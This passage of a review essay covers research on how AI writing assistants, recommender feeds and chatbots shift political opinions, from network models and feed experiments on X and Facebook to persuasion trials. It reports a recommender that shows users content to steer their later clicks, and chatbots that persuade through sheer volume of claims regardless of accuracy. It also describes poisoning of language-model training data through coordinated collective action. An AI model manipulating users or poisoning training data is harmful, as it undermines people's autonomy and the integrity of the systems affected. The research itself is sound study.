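Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated their model on a real Twitter network with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections. For $f$, they used curves estimated from Gemma's actual edits instead of the straight-line formula. Users' innate opinions fell into two groups, centered on 0.25 and 0.75. The researchers randomly chose some users as AI adopters, and Gemma edited all of those users' posts and no one else's.

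On abortion, where Gemma's edits leaned in favor, the long-run average opinion became more favorable as the share of adopters rose. With 60% adopters, the shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias, the most extreme result across the settings tested. The shift was largest when users had little stubbornness and when the two camps were almost equal but the AI favored the slightly smaller one. In the linear version of the model, a factor of 8.9 would require stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. The ratio can also be large because the one-off bias is very small, so a large ratio does not necessarily mean that opinions moved far.

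It is also generous to assume that most users will send every post through the same model indefinitely. LinkedIn's decision to drop its tool suggests that such demand isn't guaranteed. But people do seem to accept an AI draft once they have one. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, writers changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Yet most said they didn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. Warning a new group of writers about such distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred the AI text.

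Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not clearly reduce the distortion. Generating several drafts and picking the one predicted to be most faithful cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The more faithful drafts also made writers seem less clear and less confident than the usual AI drafts did. A company that tests several assistants and keeps the one whose drafts users accept most often would therefore tend to discard the faithful one, much as engagement tests can select for rankings that change people.

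### One instruction on X

The direction of a bias can depend on a few words that users never see. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined "Explain this post" by running Grok with the instructions that X has published for the feature. They used 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and ran each post five times. Grok returned three claims per run, for a total of 1,170. Another language model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

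For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. In a statistical model, the estimated gap in support between the two groups of posts was 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

They then repeated the test, leaving out one of X's four content guidelines each time. The guideline responsible for most of the gap reads: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for being oneself regardless of what others think.) Including it widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so even a careful reader of the instructions might not predict its effect on that topic.

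The study used posts from 2016 on a single topic, and it measured Grok's claims, not their effect on readers. It is still good evidence that a platform can change the slant of its AI by editing one line. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that current EU law would prevent this. Grok's slant was the opposite of Gemma's, whose edits on abortion leaned in favor. Such biases may partly cancel for people who use several platforms, but not for those who use only one.

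### Do writers change their own minds?

In the network model, an edit affects what others read but not what the writer thinks. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested the effect on writers in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad.

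Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in a given sentence. In a survey afterward, 45% of those who had used the assistant favorable to social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The overall shift was about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile.

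Participants who wrote quickly were more affected, but those who spent four to six minutes on the task also leaned toward the assistant's side, so laziness doesn't fully explain the effect on the posts. Few people noticed the bias. Only 10% of participants whose views matched the assistant's found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. A suggestion appears before the writer has finished thinking, so the writer considers whether they agree with it instead of working out what they believe. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Even rejected suggestions could influence what people wrote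 about, because some participants went on to argue against them. Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit any sentence, but they had no control over which ideas the assistant offered.

The assistant in the 2023 experiment was far more one-sided than an ordinary product, few people have entrenched views on the topic, and participants were surveyed soon after writing. An important open question is how long the change lasts. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the shift would last if the assistant moved participants' innate opinions, but if it moved only their current opinions, their innate opinions would gradually pull them back. A writer's reaction to their own edited posts could also increase the network effect, but only if it weakened their attachment to their innate opinion. If it only replaced attention to other people, the average shift in the formula would be the same.

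### When the model learns from its users

So far $\nu$ has been fixed, but companies retrain their models, partly on what people write and prefer. Retraining can either remove a bias or preserve it. In a simple extension of the earlier example, not taken from any of the papers, the company resets $\nu$ after every step to the average of the edited posts. With stubbornness of 0.2, the AI gradually adopts its users' average and the population returns to 0.5. With no stubbornness, the users and the AI both reach 0.52 after one step and stay there. If the company instead keeps $\nu$ 0.2 above the population's current opinion, the lasting shift at stubbornness 0.2 rises from 0.057 to 0.08, because $\nu$ rises as people move toward it.

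*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a more worrying version in which the loop also makes people too confident. Everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown quantity and keeps taking measurements with random errors. The AI forms its belief partly from its users' beliefs, and each user combines their own measurements with the AI's belief. Users and the AI treat each other's beliefs as independent evidence, even though those beliefs already include their own, so both count the same evidence twice.

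Let $a$ be the AI's trust in each user, $b$ each user's trust in the AI, and $N-1$ the number of users. Each time confidence passes from the users to the AI and back, it is multiplied by $(N-1)\,a\,b$. If this product is greater than 1, confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add to it only at a steady rate. New measurements then never correct the early errors, and the group becomes certain of something false. If the product is less than 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough to lock in a false belief.

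If the AI adds up the confidence of all its users, the formula would put the threshold at about 0.00004 for a platform with 550 million users, which makes lock-in look almost inevitable. If it averages their confidence instead, $a$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the condition becomes $b>1$, so lock-in requires users to trust the AI's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow. The size of the user base therefore matters less than how a company combines feedback and how much its users defer to the result.

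The group also looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 conversations between ChatGPT models and users of a free website. As a proxy for lock-in, they measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward when a new version replaced an old one, which fits the hypothesis. In an analysis that followed individual heavy users, all six measures of variety declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. What people type into a chatbot also depends on what they use it for, so this is weak evidence about their beliefs.

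Experiments on simpler judgments give better evidence that people absorb an AI's bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of trials when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3% when it matched. Working with the AI increased their bias. People may well defer less on political questions, where they have opinions to defend.

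### Populations made of language models

Nobody has measured what happens when a whole society writes and reads through a biased language model, so some researchers simulate the people with language models too. Qiu and colleagues gave 100 copies of a small OpenAI model opinions on topics such as population decline. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model summarized everyone's beliefs, and the copies updated theirs after reading the summary. On all four topics the population converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. An authority that only averaged opinions would have brought them together somewhere in between. The shift to the extreme must therefore have come from the language models themselves, and it isn't clear that people's opinions would shift the same way.

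Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, show that such simulations can be misleading without a baseline. They set two campaigns against each other in a population of language-model characters, and also ran the same population with no campaign. Opinions drifted even without a campaign, and on some claims this drift accounted for a sizeable part of what would otherwise have looked like the campaigns' influence. Once they subtracted the drift, the remaining changes followed the strength of the evidence for a claim more closely than which side was campaigning. Populations also consistently lost diversity without outside influence. Some campaigners failed to argue for their assigned side, particularly when it conflicted with established evidence.

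The starting opinions were also artificial. In a pilot, Nasim and Fay let the characters choose their own opinions, but every character hedged, so the researchers had to assign opinions that disagreed. They cite a benchmark, based on real group discussions, in which language models playing people converged too much. This bias is a particular problem for research on lock-in and polarization because a simulated population may reach consensus even if the system under study has no effect.

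Results also depend on which language model simulates the people. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had language models debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. As in many of the mathematical models, more contact between camps made convergence easier, and more segregation could preserve differences. But two language models in comparable networks changed their opinions in different ways, so a conclusion drawn from one model may reflect that model's behavior more than social influence.

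Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, treat their results as hypotheses for this reason. They simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, with language models playing both the people and the AI they consulted. Giving the AI a profile of the user increased its influence when it had instructions to agree or disagree. A neutral AI had more influence in like-minded groups than in mixed ones. The second result is at least consistent with the extra-neighbor model, in which the AI's influence grows with the distance between $\nu$ and what a person's contacts say. A neutral AI adds little to a group that already contains both sides, but it may be the only moderate voice in a group that leans one way.

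As AI agents begin to run accounts on social networks, such simulations will also directly describe some of the participants. Differences between models are then part of the finding, because how a discussion drifts could depend on which company's agents have joined it.

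## What changes when users anticipate the system?

Real users sometimes plan around a recommender system, whereas people in nearly all the models so far only react to it. For example, someone may skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want twenty more like it. Clicks then depend both on what people like and on how they expect the system to use those clicks, and a platform that wants to steer its users has to predict how they will respond to its rules.

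### The platform moves first

In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described markets in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. A Stackelberg mean-field game has one leader and so many followers that no single follower can shift the population. For a recommender, the leader is the platform, its policy $a$ is the ranking rule, and each user chooses a strategy $\pi$, such as which posts to click on.

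The game has two nested parts. Under a given rule, everyone's behavior must be a best response to the rule and to the population distribution, and that behavior must in turn produce the distribution:

$$\pi_a\in\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi;\,a,\mu_a),\qquad \mu_a=\text{the distribution when everyone follows }\pi_a$$

The platform then picks the rule that gives the best result once users have responded:

$$\max_a\; R(a,\mu_a)$$

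Here $J$ is a user's payoff and $R$ is the platform's. The inner problem is a mean-field game, which the platform must solve again for every rule it considers. In mean-field control, users are passive and make no choices, so there is no inner problem.

Bensoussan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games*, prove that the solution for infinitely many followers approximately solves the game with $N$ followers. Whatever the leader does, no follower gains much by deviating from this solution, and the leader's policy is close to the best available. Followers may learn of the leader's moves after different delays, as users do when a ranking changes without notice. If the delays take discrete values, such as whole days, the error shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$ when up to three numbers describe a follower, and like $N^{-1/n}$ when $n$ numbers do and $n$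 is above four. For 550 million users, ignoring constants, the error is about 0.0065 with three numbers and 0.13 with ten. The rate improves to $1/\sqrt N$ for any $n$ in a special case where followers respond only to averages over the population.

*Multiscale Control of Stackelberg Games* (Herty, Steffensen and Thünen, 2020) comes closest to opinion dynamics. Its followers average one another's positions, as in the mean-field control of opinions, but each also chooses a push of their own. Formal calculations, not rigorous proofs, give conditions under which the limit of infinitely many followers can be taken before, between or after the followers' and leader's optimizations with the same result. However, the followers cooperate to minimize a shared total cost. Self-interested people approach a target more slowly, as in the earlier comparison of mean-field control with a game, so a platform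 that assumed cooperation would overestimate how strongly its users respond.

The notation $\mu_a$ also suggests a single equilibrium, but users may have several under the same rule. Suppose people choose between two topics and gain 1 from following the topic that everyone else follows. The platform wants them on topic A and offers a bonus $b$ for choosing it. If everyone is on topic B, a user gains by switching only if $b$ is above 1, so a bonus of 1.01 seems to be enough. But if the gain from following the same topic as everyone else is really 1.02, the whole population may stay on B, and the platform's plan fails completely because of an error of 0.02. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games*, have the leader plan for the worst equilibrium. They show that even then the leader's loss need not vanish as the error in its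 model shrinks. They propose that the leader also plan for outcomes in which users settle for slightly less than their best choice. In the example, that means offering a bonus somewhat larger than the estimated minimum.

### Unequal foresight

These games assume that users know the platform's rule and work out their best response to it, whereas the earlier models treat users as passive. Most people are probably closer to the passive users. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expects strategic behavior by users to be "relatively limited", because it requires them to plan ahead using some mental model of how the system will react.

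A long-horizon recommender takes into account how its users will change in response to what it shows them. The one that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained showed left-wing users right-wing posts because of what those users would click on afterwards. Researchers who study systems of several learning agents call this opponent shaping, which means that one learner chooses its actions partly for their effect on how another learner will change. A user could in principle shape the recommender in the same way. But the platform can observe millions of people and test different rules on them, whereas a user sees one feed and has to guess the rule behind it. Bob, whom a single video turns into a conspiracy theorist, would have to recognize that video as the start of a sequence to protect himself.

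### When does planning pay?

Whether planning is worth the trouble depends on how much of a person's feed responds to that person's own clicks. An invented example makes this precise. Posts run from 0 (calm) to 1 (dramatic). In the moment, everyone most enjoys posts at $x=0.8$, but they would prefer a feed at $d=0.4$. User $i$ clicks on posts that average $s_i$, and the platform sets that user's feed at

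$$y_i=h\,s_i+(1-h)\,\bar s$$

where $\bar s$ is the average over all $N$ users and $h$ is the degree of personalization. The user's cost is $(s_i-x)^2+(y_i-d)^2$, the sacrifice of passing up enjoyable posts plus the annoyance of a feed they don't want. Changing $s_i$ by one unit changes the user's own feed by $h+(1-h)/N$, so the best response satisfies

$$x-s_i=\Big(h+\frac{1-h}{N}\Big)(y_i-d)$$

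If the system learns only from pooled data ($h=0$), a user among 550 million should adjust their clicks by less than a billionth. Everyone clicks at 0.8, gets a feed at 0.8 and has a loss of 0.16. If the feed is fully personal ($h=1$), population size has no effect. Everyone clicks at 0.6, gets a feed at 0.6 and has a loss of only 0.08. Users therefore have a reason to adjust their clicks in a population of any size, as long as the system personalizes.

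In the example, the platform also has a reason to limit what users can achieve. A platform that anticipates its users and earns more from dramatic clicks will choose pooled data, because personalization lowers the average click from 0.8 to 0.6. Real platforms also gain from personalization because tastes differ, so they may still choose to personalize.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) analyzes the same incentive when the platform sorts people into groups. The platform commits to a rule, observes what each user watches during a trial period and then recommends one type of content to them. A single user cannot change what the platform infers about a group but can change which group it puts them in. If users care enough about the later recommendations, some of them will no longer choose what to watch based only on what they like.

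In the paper's main example, a majority and a minority both enjoy most mainstream content, and each also has its own category. Watching mainstream content makes a user look like part of the majority, so minority users do best by avoiding it, even though they would enjoy most of it. In the printed solution, they also watch everything in their own category, whether they like it or not, but this brings them no benefit under the rule stated there, because the platform already recommends minority content to anyone who avoids the rest. The platform and its users have the same goal in this model, so the loss doesn't come from a conflict of interest. Haupt and colleagues prove that, when there are two groups, each member of a group that distorts its viewing would be at least as well off if the other members watched sincerely. The distortion makes the group's tastes look more extreme to the platform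 than they are, which makes its ordinary members harder to recognize.

### Do people actually do this?

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether users plan their behavior around a recommender, using a music player built for the study. The researchers recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions, and the player always picked songs at random, so any difference in behavior came from what participants believed. The researchers told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, some participants learned that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and the rest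 received neither message.

Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information. Participants told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time mattered.

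Information about the algorithm mattered about equally to participants who expected recommendations from it and those who didn't, which surprised the researchers. If planning were the only explanation, the information should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. The researchers suggest that participants carried over habits from services such as Spotify. Participants may also have just done what the instructions emphasized, but those told about listening time used likes less than the uninformed group did, even though their instructions never mentioned likes. The effect of expecting recommendations is therefore better evidence of planning than the effect of information about the algorithm.

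About 47% of participants described planning of this kind on real platforms. One gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands, and others used private browsing or separate accounts. The 47% is a rough figure because ChatGPT sorted the answers, and the share varied across ten separate sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Haupt's group surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and around 60% said they did something to influence their feed. Neither sample represents the general population, and people who try to change their music recommendations may not notice when a feed is changing their politics.

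### Acting together

The pooled version of the drama example leaves people worse off than they need to be. If everyone clicked at 0.6 instead of 0.8, each person's loss would fall from 0.16 to 0.08. But one person who then returned to 0.8 would cut their own loss to 0.04, and the feed would barely change. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) connects this temptation to free-ride with the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action.

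A group that overcomes the problem can be surprisingly small. In Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, a fraction $\alpha$ of the population agrees to change its data in the same way. The members might add a hidden watermark to their videos, for example, and try to make the platform's classifier associate it with high quality. An ideal classifier gives each item the label that is most common among similar items in its data. The collective therefore has to outnumber only the ordinary items that already carry the signal, and not the whole population. To succeed in a share $S$ of cases, it is enough to have

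$$\alpha=\frac{\Delta\,\xi}{1-S+\Delta\,\xi}$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, and $\Delta$ is the largest lead any other label has over the desired one among those items. If one item in a thousand contains the signal and the lead is 0.5, a collective of 0.5% succeeds at least 90% of the time. If the signal is ten times rarer, 0.05% is enough. If members can change their content but not its label, the collective must be larger, because only members whose content already has the desired label can help. Imperfect classifiers also make success less certain, and in 2024 Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of their analysis.

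Experiments tested the theory on almost 30,000 resumes from a platform for freelancers, using a language model trained to label each resume with skills. When the collective could change both the text and the labels, fewer than 100 modified resumes were enough for nearly perfect success. When it could change only the text, it needed a few hundred. Better-trained models were easier to influence because they learned the planted pattern more reliably.

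The same strategy can work on recommenders. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who insert an artist's song at well-chosen positions in their playlists. Using a model that a major streaming platform released, they found that fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about as often in that data. Other songs kept most of their recommendations. On a platform with 550 million equally active users, 0.01% of the data would come from 55,000 people. A fan club may be able to organize that many, but most users could not.

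Larger groups are also harder to coordinate. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that mistakes in following the plan weaken a collective, especially mistakes in the labels, so organizers may do better with a small group that makes few mistakes than with a larger, less careful one. Groups can also interfere with each other, and according to *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), the outcome depends on their sizes and how closely their aims align.

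Some users act to help others rather than to improve their own feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models people who jointly resist a recommender's suppression of certain content, and cites evidence that users who believe an algorithm hides posts by marginalized people try to counteract it. The mathematics is the same whatever the cause. Hardt's group acknowledges that its results are technically related to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model through its training data. A propaganda operation with enough convincing accounts could use the same strategy as the fans, without the problem of free-riders.

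### Protection for the user, worse data for everyone

When users anticipate the system, both they and the platform can benefit in the short run. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes someone who likes four in five horror films and one in five comedies. The platform recognizes only three types of user: those who click on horror, those who click on comedy and those who click on anything. If this person clicks on everything they like, the platform assigns them to the last type and shows them equal amounts of horror and comedy, so they enjoy half of what they see. If they ignore every comedy, the platform shows them 99% horror, so they enjoy about 80% of what they see and the platform gets more clicks.

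But the platform now has a false record of someone who never clicks on comedies. If it considered demoting some horror films as toxic, it would predict from its data a loss of clicks, although this user might click on comedies instead. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that such a forecast can have the wrong sign, leading a platform to reject a change that would have reduced toxic content and raised its own payoff. Collecting different data may not help for long, because users who find out that a platform has switched from likes to viewing time can start to manage their viewing time.

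Users who choose their ratings strategically can also harm users who don't. If someone gives a thumbs-up to a song they hate, that rating enters the pooled data as evidence that people with similar tastes would like the song. Letting users state their preferences directly would avoid some of this harm, if the platform acts on those preferences.

A user who plans ahead could even defeat the click-driven feed in Rossi's model, which shows whichever of two positions has the higher click rate so far. Suppose a mild supporter with an innate opinion of 0.30 clicks only on the position that currently has the lower rate. The feed then keeps switching sides, and the person's opinion averages 0.15, the same as with random articles. The platform records a click rate of about 5% for both positions, which gives no information about what this person believes. This protects the user completely, but the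 user must know the exact ranking rule and decide at every headline whether to click.

It also requires people to know in advance which feed they want. The strategic users in the music, film and minority examples all have fixed preferences and plan for a feed that satisfies them. If a system changes those preferences, people may keep planning skillfully for what they now want, and so help the system steer them.

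Strategic clicks also make manipulation harder to detect. The method that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed for predicting preference shifts infers preferences from choices. If users start skipping political videos to keep them from filling the feed, the method would infer that they had lost interest in politics. An auditor could then blame the recommender for a change in preferences that never happened, or miss a real one because users had adjusted their clicks to hide it.

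## How large are the effects measured on real platforms?

Researchers can randomly assign people a feed and then ask them their opinions, rather than infer those opinions from clicks, which can mislead when they are strategic. Experiments of this kind on X and Facebook have found average opinion changes ranging from undetectable to a few percentage points. Conversations with chatbots can move opinions on policy by around ten points on a 100-point scale, at least when researchers pay people to have them, but most of that effect fades within months.

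### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that Nature Asia summarized. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed. That summer, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, chosen at random. Beforehand, 76% of them had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for people who hadn't been using it and one that switched it off for people who had.

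The table gives the averages at the end of the seven weeks, without statistical adjustments.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top policy priorities that Republicans favor | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
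| Negative toward Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people's answers more conservative. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. That would move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 55th percentile. The separate effects were 0.11 for policy priorities, 0.08 for the Trump investigations and 0.12 for the war in Ukraine. Engagement rose by 0.14.

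A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters) changed by −0.004, which is almost zero. In a summary by the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. The index moved 0.017 in the conservative direction, with a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, judging by the reported p-value. The experiment therefore rules out a reversal as large as the shift caused by switching the algorithm on. The estimate for switching off is also more precise, because it comes from 3,759 people, compared with 1,206 for switching on.

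Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative political activists, whose posts then also appear in a chronological feed. At the end of the study, the researchers recorded what each person's chronological feed contained, whichever feed they had been assigned. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for those who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed off it. Switching the algorithm off didn't significantly change whom people followed. The list of followed accounts therefore works as a memory in the closed loop, because the algorithm influences whom people follow and those follows remain after it is switched off.

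This explanation is plausible, but nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again during the study. The claim that its effect lasts rests on a comparison of two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study began. Giving both groups the same mix of age, education and other recorded traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in unrecorded ways, such as wanting more control. The table does offer some support for a lasting effect, because after seven weeks people new to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along.

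It is also unclear which change in the feed moved opinions. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The share of posts from news organizations changed much more, falling from 26.7% to 11.3%, and the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Seeing less news could matter as much as seeing more posts from activists, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

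The shift may not have been intentional. Gauthier and colleagues report that earlier research found the platform's algorithm already favored right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. If this tendency is a side effect of ranking by engagement, that would explain why it has persisted under both owners, although the data don't rule out a deliberate choice by either.

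### The earlier null results at Meta

Before the X study, the best evidence came from experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one that moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and the Facebook users saw less uncivil content. Yet their views on issues, their feelings about the other party and their political knowledge did not change significantly.

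*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, which kept the algorithm but changed what it favored. For three months, the researchers showed 23,377 users less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, cutting its share from 53.7% to 36.2%. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and opinions of the candidates. The study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

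The switch-off experiment in the X study nearly repeated the Meta experiment with the chronological feed and had the same result. If Gauthier and colleagues had run only that half, they would have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect. But switching off a feed after years of use can't show what the feed did to people when they first joined, so Facebook and Instagram may have had an effect that the Meta experiment could not detect. We don't know whether they did, because nobody has run the switch-on experiment there, and the X result may not carry over to platforms with different content and owners with different aims.

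The results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. Like the Facebook study, the X study found no effect on affective polarization. Opinions about current events and policy priorities did shift on X, but Nyhan and colleagues mostly measured attitudes that change more slowly. The shift on X was 0.12, exactly at the limit of what the Facebook study could rule out.

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit the explanation based on followed accounts, because leaving also cuts people off from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, from 2020, leaving Facebook and Instagram seemed to reduce support for Trump, although that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

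### More or less hostility in the feed

Switching between feeds changes many things at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only users' exposure to hostile political posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They asked 1,256 American X users to install a browser extension that sent their algorithmic feed to a language model before displaying it. The model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of an average feed.

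The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three used only to measure a baseline. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while comparison groups saw their feeds in the usual order. The next day, participants rated the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by 2.11 points, and seeing more lowered them by 2.48 points. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. Northeastern University's account of the version published in *Science* in 2025 also reports effects of about 2 points in each direction.

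Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X. But the estimates are imprecise, with intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and −4.79 to −0.17 degrees. The effects were also about equal in size, even though exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in one experiment and rose by 23% in the other. Either an increase in hostile posts has a larger effect than an equal reduction, or chance has distorted at least one of the estimates.

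Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale in short surveys within the feed, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. Neither difference was detectable by the final survey. Nobody has reported whether the change in warmth outlasted the study by more than a day.

The effect on warmth seems to contradict the null result for affective polarization on X a year earlier. One possible reason is that X's algorithm changes the amounts of entertainment, news and activism together, so its effects on hostility partly cancel, while reranking by hostility avoids this cancellation.

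### Conversations with chatbots

A feed influences people through many brief posts, whereas a chatbot can argue with one person for ten minutes and answer each objection. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. They instructed each model to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, a conversation moved participants 9.4 points more than a control group. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move them 15.9 points. Conversations had effects 41% to 52% larger than reading a 200-word message written by the same models.

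Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) discusses an experiment by Hause Lin, David Rand and others with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump raised support for their candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. In Massachusetts, similar conversations about legalizing psychedelic drugs moved people by more than 10 points. The Friedkin–Johnsen model would predict this difference if people are more stubborn about candidates than about unfamiliar ballot questions.

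Newer systems are also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI's effect was still 4.6 points larger than the debaters'. Its advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did, so this kind of advantage doesn't depend on accuracy.

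Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, one model, GPT-4o, retained between 36% and 42% of its effect after a month. In the 2026 trials, 2,782 people answered again five to ten months later, most of them after about ten. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

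These figures don't fit a steady rate of decay. If 40% of an effect survived each month, less than a thousandth would remain after eight months. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of a shift disappears quickly while a small part lasts. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a conversation would move a person's current opinion a lot and their innate opinion a little.

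Repetition could therefore matter more than the strength of a single conversation. Suppose someone has one such conversation a month, 40% of the accumulated effect carries over to the next month, and each conversation adds as much as the first. The total effect right after each conversation would approach 1.7 times that of a single one. Assuming equal additions is generous, because the tenth conversation on a topic surely contains less new material than the first.

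The evidence on behavior is mixed. In the 2026 trials, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. Effects on attitudes and behavior were uncorrelated in that study, so a model that predicts opinions perfectly might still predict behavior poorly.

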